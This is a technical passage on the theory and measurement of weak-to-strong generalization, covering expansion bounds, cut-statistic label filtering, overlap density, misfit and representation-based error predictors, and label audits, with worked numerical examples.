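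### Only clusters that a network can separate

HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, turned this dependence into a theory. For a group of images S and a function g that assigns a number to each augmented picture, they define

Q_S(g) = E[(g(x) − g(x⁺))²] / E[(g(x) − g(x′))²].

In the numerator, x and x⁺ are augmented versions of the same image. In the denominator, x and x′ are drawn independently from S. The ratio is 0 if S splits into two parts that no augmentation connects and g takes a different constant value on each.

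Earlier theory required this ratio to be at least some β > 0 for every function. HaoChen and Ma require it only for functions that the network can compute with a linear layer on top. A class may then consist of thousands of disconnected pieces, as long as the network can't separate them. When the clusters are similar in size, the bound on a linear classifier's squared error is roughly the share of augmented pairs that cross between clusters, divided by β.

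They show how much the choice of network can matter, using examples made of d numbers, each 1 or −1. Augmentation shrinks all but the first s numbers without changing their signs, so augmented versions of different examples are never identical. The label is one of the first s numbers. A linear network needs a representation of only s dimensions to classify perfectly. If the network can compute any function, contrastive training may produce a useless representation even with 2^(d−1) dimensions. For d = 20 and s = 5, these are 5 and 524,288 dimensions.

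Lang and colleagues restrict expansion in much the same way, to sets that a student can produce. HaoChen and Ma also report an experiment in which ResNet-18 could separate CIFAR-10 into only a small number of clusters. This may be the closest existing image test of expansion restricted to a model class, but it involves no weak teacher. The result also may not carry over to a vision transformer, since the added pixels misled one in Saunshi and colleagues' experiment. Training only a linear classifier on top of a frozen pretrained transformer gives a much smaller student class than retraining every layer, so expansion could hold for the first student and fail for the second.

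### A direct test with AlexNet's labels

The 2023 image experiment by Burns and colleagues would suit a direct test. In it, a self-supervised vision model learned ImageNet classes from AlexNet's labels. AlexNet labels every image, so only Theorem B.1 applies unless the experimenter creates an uncovered group by discarding AlexNet's least confident labels.

The simplest oracle would apply random crops, flips and colour changes to a bad image until AlexNet labels one of the results correctly. Researchers could then calculate c and check robustness on these pairs as they do for film reviews. People would have to inspect some of the pairs, because a crop can remove the object that gave the image its label. An image generator could make larger changes, such as replacing the background.

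Searching for the smallest change to an image that makes AlexNet label it correctly would be a mistake. Image classifiers often change their answer after an alteration too small to see, and the student would probably give the original and altered images the same label. Its accuracy on the altered images would then match its accuracy on the originals, which the teacher mislabels. The bound would be close to the student's true error, but only because the measurement had in effect counted how many of the teacher's mistakes the student corrects, which is what expansion is supposed to explain.

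The theory is also hard to test on ImageNet. AlexNet is wrong on roughly 43% of the images, and the theory requires an error rate below 50% in every class, so it would exclude many of the harder classes. At an error rate of 43% and c = 0.8, the bound rises by 0.04 for every percentage point of weak error and by 0.03 for every percentage point of non-robust images. The validation set has 50 images per class, and AlexNet would get about 21 of them wrong. With so few images, the student's accuracy on their neighbours has a 95% margin of error of about 0.2. The training set is larger, but AlexNet learned from those images and makes fewer mistakes on them.

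Having 1,000 labels is less of a problem. With more than two labels, the student can disagree with AlexNet on an image that AlexNet mislabels and still be wrong. Such disagreements raise the weak error without counting as corrections, so the bound still holds but is looser.

Camelyon17, one of the datasets in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, would make an easier first test. Its microscope images show lymph-node tissue and are labelled as tumour or normal. Tissue has no natural top or bottom, so rotating or reflecting a square image gives eight versions that are equally realistic and have the same true label. If the experimenter defines these eight as neighbours, the definition is symmetric and the list is complete. An exact count can then replace the oracle, and checking eight labels is enough to establish strict robustness.

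These neighbourhoods might be too small. If AlexNet gets most of its bad images wrong in all eight orientations, c will be low, and the experimenter will have to add other changes, such as variations in stain colour. The same paper also covers wildlife photographs (iWildCam) and satellite images (FMoW). Repeating the measurement on those would begin to show whether students correct more of their teachers' mistakes when c is higher.

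## Checks that use only representations and weak labels

Engineers who rely on a weak teacher usually lack the true labels that the direct tests need. They have weak labels, a pretrained representation and, after training, the student's predictions. Several methods use these to choose better training data or predict how well a student will do, but none estimates the expansion constant.

### The cut statistic

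One simple check is whether an example's weak label matches those of its nearest neighbours. Muhlenbach and colleagues proposed the cut statistic as a way to find mislabelled training examples, and Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag (2022), in *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*, used it to filter weak labels:

1. Turn each covered example into a vector with a pretrained network, and link two examples if either is among the other's 20 nearest neighbours.
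2. Give each link the weight w_ij = 1/(1 + distance), so that closer neighbours count for more.
3. Call a link cut if its two examples have different weak labels. For each example i, add up the weights of its cut links to get J_i.
4. Compare J_i with its expected value if the weak labels were random. If p_i is the share of all covered examples that have i's weak label, J_i would have mean (1 − p_i)Σw_ij and variance p_i(1 − p_i)Σw_ij². Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives a score, Z_i.
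5. Train the student only on the fraction β of examples with the lowest scores.

The 2022 experiments covered seven text datasets, five ways of combining several rules into one weak label, and two students, BERT and RoBERTa. The filter improved the student's average accuracy in 61 of the 70 combinations, and the mean gain over all 70 was 3.65 percentage points. The largest gain was from 72.0% to 91.1%, on a dataset about relations between words. These figures depend on some true labels, because Lang and colleagues chose the β that gave the highest accuracy on a labelled validation set for each combination. With β fixed at 0.6, the median gain was 1.7 percentage points.

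The filter's benefit also depends on the representation used to find neighbours. In a test on IMDb film reviews, the teacher was a majority vote among the rules. A BERT student reached 78.3% without the filter and 81.9% with it when BERT also supplied the neighbours. The student reached 87.2% when the neighbours came from a copy of BERT trained on sentiment labels from another dataset.

The cut statistic's connection to expansion is clearest when there are two labels and neighbours always share their true label. A cut link then always joins a good example to a bad one. If the teacher makes mistakes but no link is cut, no bad example has a good neighbour, and c is 0. Expansion therefore requires cut links, but the cut statistic is only a proxy for it, because counting cut links doesn't show which end of each link is wrong or which sets of examples a student can single out. On real data, a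 cut link may also join two correctly labelled examples from different classes. This is quite likely for isolated examples, since the method finds 20 nearest neighbours for every example, however far away they are.

### Mistakes that come in clusters

Suppose the two-word teacher labels 20 reviews that form four clusters of five. Every review has a link of weight 1 to each of the other four in its cluster and no links outside it. Half of the weak labels are positive, so if the labels were random, each review would have two cut links on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A review's score is its number of cut links minus 2.

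| Cluster | True label | Weak labels | Teacher's mistakes | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Negative | 4 negative, 1 positive | 1 | −1 for the four, +2 for the one |
| B | Negative | 5 positive | 5 | −2 |
| C | Positive | 4 positive, 1 negative | 1 | −1 for the four, +2 for the one |
| D | Negative | 5 negative | 0 | −2 |

Cluster B might contain five reviews that call a film "an incredible waste of time". The teacher mislabels all five in the same way, so they get the best possible score, as do the five correctly labelled reviews in cluster D. The teacher is right on 13 of the 20 reviews, or 65%. Dropping the two reviews with the worst scores raises the accuracy of the weak labels to 72%, but keeping only the better-scoring half, clusters B and D, lowers it to 50%.

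The two reviews that the filter drops first are also the only bad reviews with good neighbours. Without them, c is 0 for the negative class, and Theorem B.1 no longer applies. A robust student could have corrected both mistakes without the filter, and neither the filter nor the student's own corrections help with cluster B. Still, the filter usually improved accuracy when the neighbours came from the same pretrained network as the student. This suggests that real students leave some isolated mistakes uncorrected, perhaps because they are not robust enough.

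Instead of dropping a data point whose label disagrees with its neighbours' labels, an engineer could give it their majority label. This would correct both isolated mistakes in the example, but in the 2022 experiments it mostly failed to improve either the training labels or the student. Lang and colleagues suggest this is because a majority vote spreads mistakes when most weak labels near the true class boundary are wrong, while a filter can leave those data points out.

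The same paper gives a bound for the trade-off between the amount of data and the accuracy of its labels. If a and b are the shares of positive and negative weak labels that are wrong, the student's excess error is limited by a quantity proportional to

1 / [(1 − a − b)√n],

where n is the number of examples kept and the balance of weak labels stays the same. By this formula, keeping 60% of the data is worthwhile only if it reduces error rates of 20% to about 11%. However, the proof relies on the same independence assumption as Blum and Mitchell's co-training guarantee, which rules out clusters like B, where the mistakes depend on what the reviews say.

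### Agreement among several teachers

*DC-W2S* also uses neighbours to judge weak labels, but it measures something different. It trains a process reward model, which grades reasoning steps, on questions about how switching off one gene affects another. Six teachers label each step as correct or incorrect, and the majority vote becomes the weak label. Three teachers are the same language model with different prompts. The other three are smaller models that try to complete the reasoning from that step, and their labels depend on how often they reach the right answer. All six teachers use the true final answer, so the weak step labels still depend on true labels.

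Each step gets two scores. Self-consensus is 1 minus the variance of the six teachers' labels. Neighbourhood consensus is the average self-consensus of the 20 nearest steps in a representation. It is best understood as a measure of how easily the teachers agree about steps of that kind, and it does not measure whether neighbours share a label. If all six teachers call a step incorrect and all of its neighbours correct, the step gets a perfect neighbourhood consensus score, but the cut statistic would count all of its links as cut.

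The experiments measured how well the grader picked the best of eight attempts at each question. On a cell type absent from the training data, a grader trained on 100,000 selected examples had an F1 score of about 64.5%, and one trained on all 351,000 had 64.0%. A grader trained only on the labels that scored high on both measures, 62% of the total, had about 64%. These results suggest that much of the data is redundant. They are weaker evidence for choosing the most reliable labels, because the 100,000 examples were chosen to balance all four combinations of high and low scores. When a different model produced the reasoning, the full dataset did better, with 70.6% against 68.4% and 69.7% for two selected subsets.

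The paper's error bound adapts Theorem B.1, weighting each step by its estimated reliability instead of sorting steps into good and bad. The bound assumes that this estimate equals the probability that the weak label is right, that the weighted groups expand, and that neighbours share a true label. An F1 score tests none of these assumptions. The estimate is especially doubtful when all the teachers make the same mistake, which could easily happen because all six are Qwen3 models.

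The weighted version of expansion also compares the raw weights of the good and bad groups, whereas Lang and colleagues compare shares of each group. Using raw weights limits the size of c. With a teacher error rate of 20% and a fully robust student, c cannot exceed 0.25, so the bound cannot guarantee an error below 15%. Dividing each weight by its group's total would remove this limit.

### Overlap density

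*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) groups examples by the patterns they contain. Some contain an easy pattern that the teacher can use, some contain a hard pattern that only the student can use, and some contain both. Overlap density is the share of examples that contain both. For example, a review might call a film "horrible" and mention that the writer kept checking the time. The teacher labels it correctly because of the word "horrible". From such reviews, the student can learn that checking the time is a bad sign, and then apply this to reviews without words like "horrible".

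Nobody can observe these patterns directly, so Shin and colleagues estimate which examples overlap:

1. Find a natural break in the teacher's confidence scores, and treat the examples below it as containing only the hard pattern.
2. For each remaining example, find its largest inner product, ignoring the sign, with any of those hard-only examples. A large value suggests that the two share a pattern.
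3. Find a break in these values too. Examples above it count as overlapping, and those below it as containing only the easy pattern.

They tested the idea on 19 language datasets, with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher and a linear classifier on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the student. They also tested it on nine datasets with rule-based teachers. The student's accuracy generally rose as they increased the share of overlapping examples in the training data. Depending on the dataset and the share, the student was less accurate than its teacher, about as accurate as its teacher, or nearly as accurate as a student trained on true labels.

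Part of this improvement may come from cleaner labels. The method counts an example as overlapping only if the teacher is confident about it, and confident labels are usually more accurate. Comparing overlapping examples with easy-only examples of equal confidence would help separate the effect of overlap from the effect of cleaner labels.

Shin and colleagues also used estimated density to choose between data sources. Their algorithm samples each source, then repeatedly draws from the one with the highest estimated density plus an allowance for uncertainty. On two datasets, this could produce better students than drawing from the sources at random. But they created the sources, with densities of 0.9 and 0.1, using the same overlap detection method that the algorithm relies on. The test therefore provides little evidence on whether the method can rank sources that differ naturally.

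Their theory uses expansion directly. It assumes that wrongly labelled hard-only examples have correctly labelled overlapping neighbours, with expansion constant c. Let ε be the teacher's error rate on the hard-only examples of a class and d the student's rate of disagreement with the teacher there. For a fully robust student that agrees with the teacher on the correctly labelled overlapping examples, the bound is

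student's error on hard-only examples ≤ d + ε − 2cε.

If the teacher is right on half of these examples and the student is right on all of them, d and ε are both 0.5 and the bound is 1 − c. This is 0 when c is 1, but no better than guessing when c is 0.5.

Overlap density does not appear in this bound. Doubling the number of overlapping examples does not necessarily change c, because c compares shares. Density still matters because the student can learn the hard pattern reliably only from overlapping examples, so their number determines how much useful data the student has.

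The detection method also counts neighbours in the wrong direction for estimating c. Suppose one of 100 hard-only examples resembles every example the teacher is confident about. The method could then count all the confident examples as overlapping, even though the other 99 hard-only examples have no overlapping neighbour. Overlap density may help in choosing data, but a high value does not show that the data expand.

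### The misfit between student and teacher

Other theories explain weak-to-strong generalization without neighbours. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider tasks with numerical labels and measure error as the average squared difference. The misfit is this difference between the student's predictions and the weak labels, so it requires no true labels. Their main result is

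student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

The result requires the student to be the best fit to the weak labels within a convex class of functions, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the class is also in the class. Linear functions on a fixed representation form a convex class. The student's class must also contain the true function.

The proof is geometric. The student is the closest point in the class to the teacher. The line segment from the student to the true function stays within the class, so no point on it is closer to the teacher than the student is. The segment therefore meets the line from the student to the teacher at an angle of at least 90°. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the teacher to the true function is at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which is the inequality above.

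At first sight this contradicts Theorem B.1, where more disagreement with the weak labels makes the bound worse. Counting mistakes in a two-label problem resolves the conflict. Let α be the teacher's error rate, w the weak error, and e the share of examples on which the student is wrong but the teacher is right. Then

student's error = α − w + 2e.

If the student adds no mistakes of its own, e is 0 and every disagreement with the weak labels is an improvement, as in the misfit result. In squared-error problems, a net loss is impossible because the function class is convex and contains the true function. Charikar and colleagues do not cover classification, where expansion and robustness must limit e instead.

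They tested the result on predictions of molecular properties. For one dataset, they trained the same student on labels from eight teachers and ranked the students by teacher error minus misfit. The student with the lowest value was the best, and the full ranking nearly matched the true one, with a rank correlation of 0.93 calculated from the published averages. But the student's true error exceeded this difference by 0.04 to 0.17 for all eight teachers, so the simple inequality did not hold. A more general version allows some slack for finite samples and for a student class that only approximates the truth. The ranking also uses the teacher's true error, which requires true labels.

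Misfit alone gives the size of the change in accuracy but not its direction. When Charikar and colleagues gave the better representation to the teacher and the worse one to the student, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy. The same thing happened with the original roles when they pretrained both models on much less data, because the larger network, which was the student, then learned a worse representation than the smaller one.

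### What the student can learn and the teacher cannot

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, compare the two models' representations before the student trains on any weak labels. Their theory also covers linear models with squared error. For a set of n examples, the matrix P_w turns a list of labels into the closest approximation that the teacher can learn from its main features, with some shrinkage for regularisation. P_s does the same for the student. If y is the list of true labels, then (I − P_w)y is the part that the teacher misses. The student copies this omission only if it could have learned the missing part itself. The resulting gap between its predictions and those of a student trained on true labels is approximately

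‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² / n.

Since y is unknown, Xue and colleagues replace this quantity with the norm of P_s(I − P_w), which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any list of labels. The student should do better when this norm is smaller.

In one of their examples, the labels have a variance of 1, the student has a feature equal to the true label, and the teacher has a noisy version of it. The teacher's error is 0.4. Its predictions contain noise and are too close to zero, because regression on a noisy feature shrinks them. The student's main feature can reproduce the shrinkage but not the noise, so the student's error is 0.16.

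This student also has many irrelevant features, which let it fit the weak labels on its training data almost perfectly. This does little harm on new data, so the overfitting is called benign. The student's misfit is close to 0 on the training data but 0.24 on new data, which is exactly its gain over the teacher. Anyone who uses misfit to predict a gain should therefore measure it on new data.

Xue and colleagues argue that the expansion theory of Lang and colleagues misses this case because it attributes correction to underfitting. This is only partly right, because the weak error in Theorem B.1 measures disagreement over the whole population, and a student can match its training labels while disagreeing with the teacher elsewhere. However, comparing representations explains when this will happen, which expansion does not.

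The experiments used the same student model while varying the teacher. The teachers were 150 small transformers for molecular prediction, 22 embedding models for questions about ethics, and 28 language models for science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension. In every setting, the norm correlated strongly with the student's error. For smaller language models on the reading-comprehension dataset, the norm still predicted the error well, while the size of the teacher's representation predicted it poorly. The language-model experiments retrained every layer of the student, which the theory does not cover.

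These results support using the norm to choose a teacher for a particular student and dataset. They don't show that the norm can predict how hard a task is, because it ignores the labels. Classifying the same reviews by sentiment or by whether the writer saw the film in a cinema would give the same norm. The norm is also a loose bound on the student's error. In the noisy-feature example, the bound is 0.4, no better than the teacher's error. A tighter version gives the correct 0.16, but it includes the error of a student trained on true labels. Both versions require a representation for the teacher, which a two-word rule does not have.

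### Why weak labels cannot identify the mistakes

When a student and its teacher disagree, representations and weak labels don't determine which is right. The misfit's two possible directions are one example of this problem. Suppose the student and teacher disagree on 120 of 1,000 covered reviews. The student's error rate is 12 percentage points lower than the teacher's if the student is right on all 120, and 12 points higher if the teacher is. The reviews, representations, weak labels and student predictions are the same in both cases.

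Assuming that neighbours share a true label helps only a little. Each cluster in the four-cluster example must then be entirely positive or entirely negative, which leaves 16 possibilities. Expansion theory also requires the teacher's error rate in each class to be above 0 and below 1/2, which leaves four possibilities, with teacher accuracies of 60%, 65%, 65% and 90%. In the 90% case, cluster B is positive and every bad review has a good neighbour, while in the true case only one of the six bad negative reviews does. The same observations are therefore consistent with strong expansion and with almost none.

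Stronger assumptions about the teacher could settle the matter. For instance, if its mistakes were independent of what the reviews say, five wrong labels in one cluster would be very unlikely. But Lang and colleagues allow any pattern of mistakes, so under their assumptions someone has to check at least a few labels.

### What a small audit can add

A modest number of true labels can be enough to choose β. In their 2022 experiments, Lang and colleagues chose β again with only 100 validation labels instead of the full validation sets, which averaged more than 2,500. Over the 14 combinations they report, the filter's average gain was 2.9 points with 100 labels and 2.8 with the full sets. Individual results varied more. For BERT on film reviews, the gain fell from 3.5 points with the full set to 0.6 with 100 labels.

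To find out whether a student has improved on its teacher, an engineer should start by checking the reviews on which they disagree. When they agree in a two-label problem, both are right or both are wrong, so those reviews don't affect the difference in their accuracy. Suppose they disagree on 120 of 1,000 reviews, and people check 50 of those 120 and find that the student is right on 40. The estimated gain in accuracy is 0.12 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 7.2 percentage points, with a 95% margin of about 3 points. Checking 50 reviews chosen at random from all 1,000 would cover only about six disagreements and give a margin of about 9 points.

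Measuring expansion also requires the mistakes that the student and teacher share. Suppose people check 100 of the 880 reviews on which the two agree and find both wrong on four. The estimated error rates are then 13.1% for the teacher and 5.9% for the student. The audited reviews now include 44 of the teacher's mistakes, 40 from the disagreements and four from the agreements. A neighbourhood oracle can rewrite each of them as a good example.

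These 44 mistakes need different weights, because each checked disagreement represents 2.4 reviews and each checked agreement represents 8.8. Suppose the student is right on the rewrites of 36 of the 40 mistakes found among disagreements and one of the four found among agreements. Its accuracy is 84% by a simple count but 73% with the weights.

The difference is large enough to make the bound wrong. If we pool the two classes and ignore robustness for simplicity, the weighted figure gives c = 0.75 and limits the student's error to 6.1%, just above the estimated 5.9%. The simple count gives c = 0.86 and a limit of 2.6%, less than half the estimated error. The weighted estimate is imprecise because it depends heavily on four reviews. One more correct rewrite among them would raise c to 0.82, so further labels should go to reviews on which the student and teacher agree.
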